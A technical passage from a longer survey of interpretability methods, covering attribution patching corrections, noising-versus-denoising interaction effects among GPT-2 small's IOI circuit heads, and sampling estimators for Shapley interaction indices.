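One interaction that linear attribution leaves out occurs inside every attention head, which multiplies an attention weight by a value. Suppose an earlier head P raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.9, and another head Q raises the value from 1 to 4. The output is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 with both heads, 0.8 without P, 0.9 without Q and 0.2 without either. A gradient predicts the drop from removing each head alone exactly, 2.8 for P and 2.7 for Q. These drops add up to 5.5, but removing both heads lowers the output by only 3.4. The difference of 2.1 is the pair's mixed difference, a synergy due entirely to the multiplication.

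The attention weights depend on another product, between a query and a key. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses this product to split an attention score into a sum over pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, for example, some heads' attention scores come from "yellow" features on the query side interacting with "banana" features on the key side. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* similarly finds high attention scores where query and key features align in a shared subspace.

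Softmax turns attention scores into weights that sum to one, so raising one weight lowers the others. The normalization steps divide the residual stream by its overall size, so the effect of one head's output depends on how much the other heads have added to the stream. The activation functions in the MLPs are also nonlinear.

A researcher can remove much of this curvature by freezing the attention patterns at their clean values, as Anthropic did in its earlier attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. Attribution then becomes linear, but the graph leaves out information. On a prompt about visiting "Aunt Sally", the earlier graph had an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but didn't show why the model attended to that word. Kamath and colleagues concede that the missing information makes the graph useless for many prompts.

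One of their interventions also suggests that freezing attention patterns hides compensation between heads. To stop the model from completing "Sally", they had to alter the attention input of roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that without freezing, later heads start attending when earlier ones stop.

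### Repairing the estimate for one head

The same curvature causes the first error. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for components that attribution patching wrongly scores near zero. These false negatives are more harmful than false positives, because researchers can recheck the top-ranked components with exact patching but will not recheck the bottom-ranked ones. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues identified two causes of these false negatives.

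The first is saturated attention. If a head attends to two tokens and scores one 5 points higher than the other, that token gets a weight of 0.993. If the corrupted prompt changes the gap to −1, the weight drops to 0.269, a fall of 0.72. But the softmax is almost flat at the clean value, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.04. The fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use a gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

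The second cause is cancellation. A component may affect the answer both directly and indirectly, through later layers that push the other way. Suppose the direct effect is −5 and the indirect effect is +4.5, for a total of −0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is −0.05, a tenth of its true size. GradDrop corrects for this by repeating the estimate once per layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect of −5. The method takes one backward pass per layer.

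Kramár and colleagues found the corrected method, AtP*, the most reliable of those they tried on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On a factual prompt, the softmax fix produced most of the improvement for the parts of attention heads. GradDrop helped less over many prompts, because different components' effects tend to cancel on different prompts.

Both repairs are meant to better approximate the exact effect of patching one component. Heads A and B in the running example have an exact effect of 0, so a perfect version of AtP* would still rank them last. The test for false negatives that Kramár and colleagues propose also estimates the effects of single components. It patches random sets of components and compares the average effect of sets that include a given component with that of sets that do not. They show that this estimate is unbiased if components do not interact.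 With each head patched 5% of the time, the estimate for head A would be 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, instead of 0. This small error in A's single effect comes from its joint effect with B.

### Adding second derivatives

Zhang and Wang trace most of the remaining error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole path from neuron to answer. The path's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, depending on the model, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%.

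Their correction uses the whole path. If δ is the change in a head's output, g the gradient of the score and H the matrix of second derivatives with respect to that output, the corrected estimate is

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

A second backward pass can compute the product Hδ without forming the full Hessian H, which would be enormous. This Hessian-vector correction takes about three times as long as plain attribution patching. For large changes, a multi-step version divides the change δ into equal parts and applies the correction at each step.

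The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44% | 34% | 23% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 52% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 20% | 8% | 4% |

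One step increased the error on Pythia-410M, where the patch changes the heads' outputs too much for a single quadratic estimate. On factual recall, most of the error remained even after five steps. Across all the heads of Pythia-410M, rather than the top five, the typical error fell from 4.4% to 1.0%, compared with 2.9% for AtP*. Zhang and Wang had to reimplement AtP* from its description for this test.

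Removing head 4.11 from GPT-2 small has an effect of 0.77 on the IOI task, the seventh largest of any head. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.17 and ranks the head 27th, which would leave it out of a circuit made of the top 26 heads. The correction raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. It hardly changes the overall order of the heads, so it mostly helps with heads near a cut-off.

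Better estimates for single edges also led to better circuits. Zhang and Wang ran six settings from the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, and in five of them the multi-step version beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD. On IOI with Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.018, while exact edge patching had scored 0.49 in the original benchmark. If the multi-step scores are close to the exact effects, the two methods should produce similar circuits, so the poor result for exact patching probably comes more from the small number of examples than from joint effects. This favors additive scores, since their circuits improved even though they still left out interactions.

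The correction is meant to include only the diagonal terms of the expansion. Zhang and Wang write that patching several components jointly would add the off-diagonal terms, which they omit because ranking single components does not require them. However, their appendix describes a fast version that computes one product for all heads at once and then extracts each head's part. Each part would then include the head's cross terms with all the others. In the running example, A and B would each get a predicted loss of 1/2, although removing either one alone causes no loss. Since the corrected scores agree well with exact single-head patching, either Zhang and Wang handled heads separately in their experiments or the cross terms were small.

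*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) offers another correction, which needs no second derivatives. The method patches a small sample of components exactly and uses the errors to adjust the estimates for the rest. Over many prompts from one task, it learns which components repeatedly have the same error. Like the other methods, it is limited to estimates that "describe individual components", and the paper concludes that these should be used alongside tests of how components work together.

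### Noising equals denoising plus an interaction

To find out how much joint effects matter on a given task, a researcher can patch each head in both directions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the head as one player and everything that bypasses it as the other. The bypass consists of the stream that skips the head and the other heads in its layer. Four runs give four scores, with each player either clean or corrupted. The interaction is

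(both clean) − (only the head clean) − (only the bypass clean) + (both corrupted).

This is a mixed difference, and a positive value again means synergy. The noising effect is the first score minus the third, and the denoising effect is the second minus the fourth. Subtracting one from the other gives

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

The identity is exact for any model. In the example of the weight and the value, with Q in the bypass, the noising effect of P is 3.6 − 0.8 = 2.8 and its denoising effect is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The difference is 2.1, the same interaction as before. Most of P's noising effect therefore comes from its interaction with Q.

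Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the head) × (change in the bypass) × (greatest curvature).

The changes are distances between clean and corrupted outputs, and the curvature is the score's curvature as a function of the stream, at any point between the four runs. The proof follows the Taylor argument but is exact, because it writes the interaction as an average of the off-diagonal part of the Hessian.

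Because the bound multiplies two distances, interactions shrink faster than single effects as the prompts become more alike. If the corrupted prompt moved P's weight and Q's value only half as far, P's noising effect would halve to 1.4, but the interaction would drop to a quarter, about 0.53. Vaidvanathan and colleagues do not calculate the greatest curvature in a real model, so the bound can explain why one set-up has weaker interactions than another, but not how large they are.

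In one experiment on six heads of the IOI circuit, each head's output was moved gradually from its clean to its counterfactual value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. It was negative for the name mover head 9.9 and positive for the S-inhibition head 8.6.

### Which tasks have strong interactions

If interactions are weak, ranking the heads by noising or by denoising should give much the same order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two effects over all heads, using exact patching throughout. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

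| Task | How the prompts differ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A small change of wording | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The year changes | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

The two IOI rows use the same model and task, so the drop from 0.919 to 0.509 comes only from the choice of corrupted prompt. The correlation is even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than. In those two cases, a list of important heads depends almost entirely on the direction of patching.

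An older result seemed to favor additive scores. In 2020, Vig and colleagues found that noising and denoising effects were nearly equal across attention heads and assumed that there was no interaction. The bound also accounts for this result, because their prompts differed by only a single pronoun.

Similar prompts make the interactions small partly because the experiment no longer tests the mechanism that depends on those interactions, so researchers should not always use such prompts. Swapping the two names leaves one name repeated in the corrupted prompt, so the swap has little effect on the heads that detect repetition. Noising would then leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, whereas one of them, 5.5, ranks second with unrelated names.

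A high correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears. If an interaction scaled every head's effect by the same factor, the heads' order would not change. Each head's interaction is with the rest of the model as a whole, so a synergy with one head can cancel a redundancy with another. A low correlation may partly reflect the many heads with effects close to zero, whose order is easily disturbed.

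### What each direction misses

Noising misses redundant pairs, such as the OR pair, and denoising misses synergistic ones, such as the AND pair. Gradients at the clean prompt estimate the noising effect, so EAP and its corrected versions miss redundant pairs too. In the IOI circuit, noising ranks several backup name movers far too low, and denoising does the same to most of the early heads that detect the repeated name.

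Testing in both directions detects either kind of pair when it occurs alone, but it misses a head like A in the running example, which scores 0 in both. To find A's role, a researcher has to remove B first and then test A again.

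## What measured pairs show in the IOI circuit

Two studies from 2026 measured interactions between named heads of the IOI circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested pairs of heads in an otherwise intact model. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* tested each pair among ten heads in the context of every subset of the other eight. Neither study reports the SII.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair has an IOI sentence and a sentence from the same template with three unrelated names. They ablated a head by replacing its output on the IOI sentence with its output on the second sentence. The values below are the paper's cross-interactions with the sign reversed to match the mixed difference.

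### Single heads

Noising and denoising results differ most for name mover 9.9. Pasting its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Ablating it in the intact model lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks it 12th. The difference between these effects, −2.281, is the head's interaction with the rest of the model and indicates strong redundancy. Name mover 9.6 ranks 2nd by denoising but 142nd out of 144 by noising, because ablating it in the intact model raises the logit difference by 0.473.

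The early heads that detect the repeated name show the reverse pattern. For the induction head 5.5, pasting in the clean output adds 0.020, while ablation subtracts 1.082. The corrupted sentence contains no repeated name, so there is little for one head's signal about repetition to combine with. All nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads are in the top 26 by noising, but only 5.5 is in the top 26 by denoising.

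These are averages over very different prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the mean. Only tests of pairs can show which heads a given head interacts with.

### Repetition detectors and S-inhibition heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine early heads. All 36 pairs are synergistic, with mixed differences from 0.004 to 0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The sums in the table are not in the paper.

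| Early head | Role | With 7.3 | With 7.9 | With 8.6 | With 8.10 | Sum | Noising effect of the early head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Previous-token | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.037 | 0.127 | 0.252 | 0.079 | 0.495 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.147 | 0.181 |
| 0.10 | Duplicate-token | 0.043 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
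| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.064 | 0.099 | 0.167 | 0.116 | 0.446 | 0.544 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.067 | 0.240 | 0.503 | 0.203 | 1.013 | 1.082 |
| 5.8 | Induction | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.087 | 0.018 | 0.223 | 0.106 |
| 5.9 | Induction | 0.023 | 0.099 | 0.162 | 0.118 | 0.402 | 0.380 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 0.025 | 0.131 | 0.295 | 0.069 | 0.520 | 0.443 |

Heads 5.5 and 8.6 have the strongest interaction. Ablating them separately lowers performance by 1.082 and 1.214, a total of 2.296, but ablating both lowers it by only 1.793. The effect of ablating 5.5 is almost halved when 8.6 is already ablated.

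The sums suggest that most early heads send a separate share of their signal through each S-inhibition head. If each S-inhibition head relays a separate share of the signal from 5.5, the mixed difference of 5.5 with each one equals the share it relays, and the four values add up to the noising effect of 5.5. If the signal needs all four S-inhibition heads at once, each mixed difference equals the whole effect, and the sum is four times the noising effect. For eight of the nine early heads, the sum is within 20% of the noising effect, which fits separate routes. The exception is 5.8, whose sum is about twice its effect. Interactions among three or more heads could also produce such sums by coincidence, so a firmer test would ablate all four S-inhibition heads and measure what each early head still contributes.

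### Reading another head's output produces synergy

Vaidvanathan and colleagues interpret the 36 positive values as serial dependence, in which the S-inhibition heads use information from the early heads. This is a weaker claim than "synergy", which suggests that two heads combine different pieces of information. A mixed difference cannot show whether they do.

Consider two invented circuits. In the first, head P writes a signal of 1, and head Q, in a later layer, doubles whatever P wrote and adds the result to the logit difference. In the second, P and Q are in the same layer and write two separate facts, and a later MLP adds 2 to the logit difference if both facts are present. The value function is the same for both circuits:

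| Intact heads | Relay | Joint computation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q | 2 | 2 |

The mixed difference is +2 for both circuits, although the relay is linear and combines nothing. The SII, the other Shapley-type indices and the extremes over contexts depend only on v, so they cannot distinguish the two circuits either.

An experimenter can distinguish the relay from the joint computation by corrupting only what Q reads from P. The metric drops by 2 in the relay and doesn't change in the joint computation, where Q doesn't read P. Wang and colleagues used this kind of test, called path patching, to trace the IOI circuit. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) instead ranks earlier heads by how much they contribute to a chosen input of a receiving head, such as the keys of an induction head. There is independent evidence that S-inhibition heads read the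 early heads' signals, so the synergy in the table mostly confirms a known route.

Components connected in series can also be redundant. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien described the early MLPs of the Greater-Than circuit as a chain in which each MLP relies on the earlier ones, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that MLP0 is synergistic with each of the next three MLPs, with values from 0.286 to 0.391. But MLP2 and MLP3 have a mixed difference of −0.134, even though MLP3 reads MLP2. The mixed difference measures only the net effect, and these two MLPs overlap in function more than they depend on each other.

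### Which backups take over

The eight backup name movers should have a larger effect once the three name movers are ablated. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the effect of noising each backup before and after ablating all three name movers together. In the last column, the three name movers count as a single player.

| Backup | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers ablated | Mixed difference |
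|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.359 | +0.237 | −0.596 |
| 10.2 | +0.052 | +0.312 | −0.260 |
| 10.6 | +0.177 | +0.274 | −0.097 |
| 11.9 | +0.045 | +0.111 | −0.066 |
| 9.7 | +0.336 | +0.364 | −0.028 |
| 10.1 | +0.110 | +0.127 | −0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | −0.009 |
| 10.10 | +0.113 | +0.098 | +0.015 |

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 attend and copy much like the name movers, but they contribute about as much with the name movers as without them. Each is redundant with the rest of the model as a whole, so the redundancy must involve something other than the three name movers. Head 10.2, which writes both names about equally, gains much more.

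Among the eight backup heads, 11.2 changes the most, switching from favoring "John" to favoring "Mary" after the knockout. It accounts for more than half of the group's total change. The negative name mover 10.7 changes from −1.249 to +0.27, more than all eight backups combined.

Testing 11.2 with only one name mover would not have revealed that its effect changes sign. Its mixed difference with 9.9 alone is −0.008, too small to distinguish from zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the change in a head's effect after removing a set equals the sum of its interactions with every non-empty subset of that set. For three name movers, the sum has three terms that pair 11.2 with one name mover, three that involve two name movers, and one that involves all three. The interaction between 11.2 and 9.9 is only one of these seven terms.

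*Conditional Co-Ablation* also uses this change to search for backups, and the results look more favorable to Wang and colleagues' list. It ranks the other 141 heads by how much their effect grows after the name movers are removed, and a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that uses only the intact model reaches 67%. This is consistent with the small changes in the table, because a backup can rank highly if its effect grows only slightly more than that of most heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also replaces outputs with zero and measures how much the whole output distribution changes, whether or not the change favors "Mary".

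Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups take over when an upstream component is ablated. They move the component's signal in steps from its clean value to its counterfactual one and measure how much a downstream unit contributes at each step. The contribution would stay flat and then rise if the unit switched on when the signal failed, but would follow a straight line if the unit were a "counterweight" that had been opposing the signal all along. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention can reach follow a straight line, and all seven are counterweights. A mixed difference uses only the two endpoints, so it can't distinguish a dormant backup from a head that was already opposing the signal. The sign changes in 11.2 and 10.7 fit an already active head better.

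### Negative values without backup

All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have negative mixed differences, from −0.112 to −0.630. These pairs are redundant under the sign convention, but neither head can substitute for the other, since the S-inhibition head supports the right answer and the negative name mover opposes it.

The effect of the negative name movers depends on other heads making a name likely. *Copy Suppression* found that head 10.7 lowers the logit of a name that the model is already about to predict. S-inhibition heads make "Mary" the likely prediction, which gives 10.7 more to suppress. Ablating the S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm from both negative name movers, from 1.25 to 0.62 for 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for 11.10.

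Ablating 8.6 alone also understates its contribution. Doing so lowers the score by 1.214 in the intact model, but would lower it by 1.844 if 10.7 were already ablated, because 10.7 normally cancels some of 8.6's benefit. A search for backups based on negative mixed differences alone would wrongly include these eight pairs. Checking each head's own effect avoids this mistake, because ablating a true backup does not improve the answer.

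### Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit

Interactions also occur between large groups of heads. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The larger ablation lowers the difference less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result.

Ablating the remaining 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so without the circuit these heads push the model towards "John". Treating the circuit and the other heads as two players gives a mixed difference of +2.52, five times that of the strongest pair in the earlier table. An additive score would predict a loss of 6.19 from ablating everything.

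The 4.75 from the usual knockout test overstates how much the circuit contributes to the working model, because it includes both the loss of the circuit's work and the harm that the other heads do when the circuit is removed.

### Ten heads in every combination

The ten heads in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* are the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one head from each early role (5.5, 3.0 and 4.11). The backup and negative name movers stay intact throughout. Each of the 45 pairs has 256 contexts. As before, a pair's synergy and redundancy are the sizes of its extreme mixed differences. The paper averages them over the pairs in each combination of roles, and also repeats the analysis with 26 heads.

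| Roles | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Induction and previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 0.203 | 0.166 | 0.419 | 0.110 |
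| Induction and name mover | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.314 | 0.124 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Previous-token and S-inhibition | 0.132 | 0.003 | 0.141 | 0.029 |
| Duplicate-token and name mover | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.136 |
| Previous-token and name mover | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.040 |
| Duplicate-token and previous-token | 0.024 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.074 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

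The two studies agree about the early heads and the S-inhibition heads. Among the ten heads, the strongest synergy is between the induction head 5.5 and the S-inhibition heads. Synergy averages 0.383 over the four pairs in the best context, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues report 0.253 in the intact model. These pairs show almost no redundancy in any context, so the sign of the interaction doesn't depend on which of the other eight heads are missing. The SII averages over the same contexts, so it can't be far below zero for these pairs.

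Two other results fit the known circuit. The previous-token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5 are synergistic, as expected if 5.5 uses the output of 4.11. The duplicate-token head 3.0 and the induction head 5.5 are purely redundant, probably because both detect the repeated name and pass a similar signal to the S-inhibition heads.

The paper also claims that pairs of heads with the same role are mainly redundant, but in its ten-head results they are more synergistic than redundant. Name-mover pairs have a synergy of 0.272 and a redundancy of 0.165, and the gap is wider for S-inhibition pairs. The main text correctly calls the S-inhibition pairs mildly synergistic, while the appendix says the prediction of redundancy holds. With 26 heads, redundancy is slightly larger than synergy for both roles, but the differences are too small to support the claim.

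Another number in the appendix cannot be right as stated. The appendix lists 0.193, for heads 5.5 and 7.3, as the strongest synergy of any pair after subtracting redundancy. But the four pairs of 5.5 with S-inhibition heads average 0.380, so at least one of them must be that high. The pair of 5.5 and 4.11, at 0.282, also exceeds 0.193. The value may instead be the smallest of the four S-inhibition pairs, since 7.3 is the weakest partner of 5.5 in the intact model.

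### Restoring a head or restoring its output

The paper claims that activation patching barely detects heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11. It bases this on a denoising score, which measures the effect of restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated. Circuit searches usually use noising instead, ablating one head in the intact model. By that measure, Vaidvanathan and colleagues rank 4.11 seventh, 10.0 tenth and 9.9 twelfth out of 144 heads, so an ordinary search would find all three.

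The paper supports the claim with a perfect rank correlation between its score and activation patching, but according to the paper itself, the two are the same quantity by definition. The correlation therefore provides no independent evidence.

The denoising effects in the two studies also differ. The last two columns of the table come from the ten-head experiment.

| Head | Ablated in the intact model | Clean output pasted in | Restored alone | Smallest to largest gain |
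|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | +0.29 | +2.58 | −0.05 | −0.27 to +0.53 |
| 9.6 | −0.47 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −1.21 to +0.19 |
| 10.0 | +0.38 | +0.82 | −0.24 | −0.25 to +0.78 |
| 7.3 | +0.51 | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.14 to +0.65 |
| 7.9 | +0.99 | +0.20 | +0.46 | +0.37 to +1.13 |
| 8.6 | +1.21 | −0.02 | +0.47 | +0.32 to +1.82 |
| 8.10 | +0.96 | +0.25 | +0.42 | +0.27 to +1.27 |
| 5.5 | +1.08 | +0.02 | +0.37 | +0.22 to +1.51 |
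| 3.0 | +0.54 | 0.00 | +0.32 | +0.16 to +1.12 |
| 4.11 | +0.45 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.04 to +0.44 |

Head 9.9 is the most useful head by one kind of denoising but useless by the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues paste in an output that 9.9 computed with the S-inhibition heads working, so it already contains "Mary". When 9.9 is the only one of the ten heads intact, it lacks the S-inhibition heads' help in selecting a name and adds nothing.

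The noising effects agree much better. Nine of the ten fall within the range of gains that the other study found, and the tenth, 4.11, exceeds its range by only 0.01. This agreement is reassuring because the two studies used different prompts and ablation methods.

### The 26-head analysis

In the larger analysis, synergy exceeds redundancy in 204 of 325 pairs (63%), compared with 35 of the 45 pairs (78%) among ten heads. Induction and S-inhibition heads again have the strongest average synergy in the table.

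These results are less certain than those for ten heads. A group of 26 heads has 67 million subsets. The 1,024 subsets of the ten heads took about 21 minutes on one processor, so evaluating all 67 million at the same speed would take more than two years. The extremes must therefore come from a sample of contexts. The list of heads also differs from that of Wang and colleagues. It includes 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 but leaves out 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9. Head 10.2 is the clearest case of a helpful head that contributes more once the name movers are gone.

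The analysis confirms that the interaction between negative name movers and S-inhibition heads is negative, averaging −0.877 when redundancy is subtracted from synergy. The paper calls this redundancy, but the single-head effects in the other study show that the negative value reflects harm that depends on the S-inhibition heads.

The effect of negative name mover 10.7 also changes sign depending on which other heads are ablated. Restoring it alone, with the other 25 heads ablated, raises the logit difference by 1.05. In the context where its effect is most negative, restoring it lowers the logit difference by 2.02. Pasting its clean output into a corrupted run lowers the logit difference by 1.61. Copy suppression can account for all three values. The clean output was computed when the model was about to predict "Mary", so it suppresses "Mary". With the rest of the circuit ablated, the model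 favours "John", so 10.7 suppresses "John".

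## Whether interactions can be computed for whole models

A complete table of scores takes 1,024 ablated runs per prompt for ten heads and about 67 million for 26, so no one can compute one for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. But scoring every pair doesn't require a complete table. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and measuring all of them in the intact model takes 10,441 runs per prompt: one with every head intact, 144 with one head ablated and 10,296 with two ablated. For 1,000 prompts, that is 10.4 million runs, about a third of the number needed to patch every edge exactly.

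Larger models are harder because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs. Butler and colleagues took about 1.7 seconds to score one set of this model's heads on 120 questions. At that speed, measuring every pair in the intact model would take a little over ten days on one processor.

These figures cover a single context, but the SII averages over all contexts, and each pair of heads in GPT-2 small has 2¹⁴² of them. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) calls exhaustive analysis infeasible because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of components. Practical methods therefore sample contexts, assume that few interactions matter, or use gradients.

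### Sampling contexts

For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the simplest estimator of the SII works as follows:

1. Draw a number from 0 to 142, with every number equally likely.
2. Choose that many of the other 142 heads at random and ablate the rest.
3. Score the model with both heads of the pair, with each one alone and with neither, and compute the mixed difference.
4. Repeat with new contexts and average the results.

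The error shrinks with the square root of the number of contexts. If the mixed difference varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 100 contexts give a standard error of 0.02. For a single prompt, that takes 400 runs for one pair of heads and 4.1 million for all pairs.

Random orderings halve the number of runs per sample, from four to about two. The experimenter restores all the heads one at a time in a random order and computes a mixed difference for each pair of neighboring heads, with the heads before them as the context. One ordering gives 143 samples, one per neighboring pair, and takes 288 runs: 145 as the heads are restored, and 143 more in which the later head of a pair is present without the earlier one. But two given heads are neighbors in only 1 of 72 orderings, so most orderings give no sample for most pairs. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) call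 this approach very inefficient in *SHAP-IQ*.

Using the same context for every pair halves the number of runs again. This method draws a probability p uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps each head intact with probability p. It scores the resulting set, then scores it again with each head switched on its own and with each pair of heads switched together. These 10,441 runs include all four sets needed for each pair, and the contexts have exactly the weights that the SII requires.

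| Design | Runs for 100 samples of every pair in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Separate contexts for each pair | 4.1 million |
| Neighbors in random orderings | 2.1 million |
| One shared context for all pairs | 1.0 million |

These numbers follow from the definitions and are per prompt. Going below one run per sample requires each run to count towards many pairs.

### Using every run for every pair

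Fumagalli and colleagues rearranged the formula for the SII to make this possible. The usual formula adds up mixed differences, which are specific to one pair. Theirs adds up the scores of all subsets T, measured relative to v(∅), and the weight of each score depends only on the size of T and on how many of the two heads it contains. Let n be the number of heads, t the number of heads in T, and m(c) the SII's weight for a single context of c heads, c!(n − c − 2)!/(n − 1)!. The weights are then:

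- +m(t − 2) if T contains both heads
- −m(t − 1) if T contains one of them
- +m(t) if T contains neither

In the running example, only three subsets have a nonzero score, and both m(0) and m(1) are 1/2. The same three runs give all three indices:

| Intact heads | v | Contribution to AC | Contribution to BC | Contribution to AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 1 | +1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| B, C | 1 | −1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
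| A, B, C | 1 | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| SII | | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |

SHAP-IQ estimates this sum from a sample of subsets. When the number of runs allows, it scores all the smallest and largest subsets, which are few, and draws the rest at random. It divides each weighted score by the probability of drawing that subset, so that rarely drawn subsets count for more. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average, that it converges to the true index, and that after K runs the chance of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ is the standard deviation of a single term. If σ is 2, the error after 8,000 runs is at most 0.1 with at least 95% probability. The same method estimates Shapley–Taylor and the other indices if the weights are changed.

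Sharing runs across pairs makes the estimates noisier. A mixed difference subtracts similar scores, so most of what they have in common cancels, but with shared runs each score enters the average individually. The effect is easiest to calculate for the Banzhaf interaction. If each head has an even chance of ablation, a pair's Banzhaf interaction is the average, over random subsets T, of a term that equals 4v(T) when T contains both heads or neither, and −4v(T) when it contains only one. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across random subsets, and the experimenter first subtracts the mean score. Each term then has a standard deviation of about 2, so a standard error of 0.02 takes 10,000 runs. That is 25 times as many as are required to sample one pair separately, but the same runs cover all 10,296 pairs. With so many pairs, about 28 would have estimates beyond ±0.06 by chance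 even if no pair interacted.

SVARM-IQ, by several of the same researchers, reduces the noise by dividing the subsets into groups and sampling each group separately. KernelSHAP-IQ fits the scores by regression instead. The shapiq package, which Fumagalli and colleagues released with their paper, computes these indices for any value function.

Butler and colleagues write that this family of methods does not scale past about 20 inputs because it enumerates every possible interaction. This is a serious limit for groups of four or five heads, but much less so for pairs, which are few enough to list in full: 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and 1,024 heads form 523,776. For pairs, the limit is the number of runs needed to reduce the noise in the scores.

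### Scoring the four sets on the same samples

An experimenter can also reduce noise by using the same samples for all four terms of a mixed difference. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* replaces absent inputs with random background values and uses the same values for all four sets. It calls this diamond sampling, after the shape the four sets make in a diagram of subsets. For attention heads, the equivalent is to use the same prompts and replacement values in all four runs.

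Let a be the score with both heads, b and c the scores with one head each, and d the score with neither. The mixed difference is a − b − c + d. Sharing samples reduces its variance if

Cov(a, b) + Cov(a, c) + Cov(b, d) + Cov(c, d) > Cov(a, d) + Cov(b, c).

The left side covers sets that differ by one head, and the right side covers sets that differ by two. The condition should usually hold, because a prompt that is easy with one set of heads is likely to be easy with a similar set.

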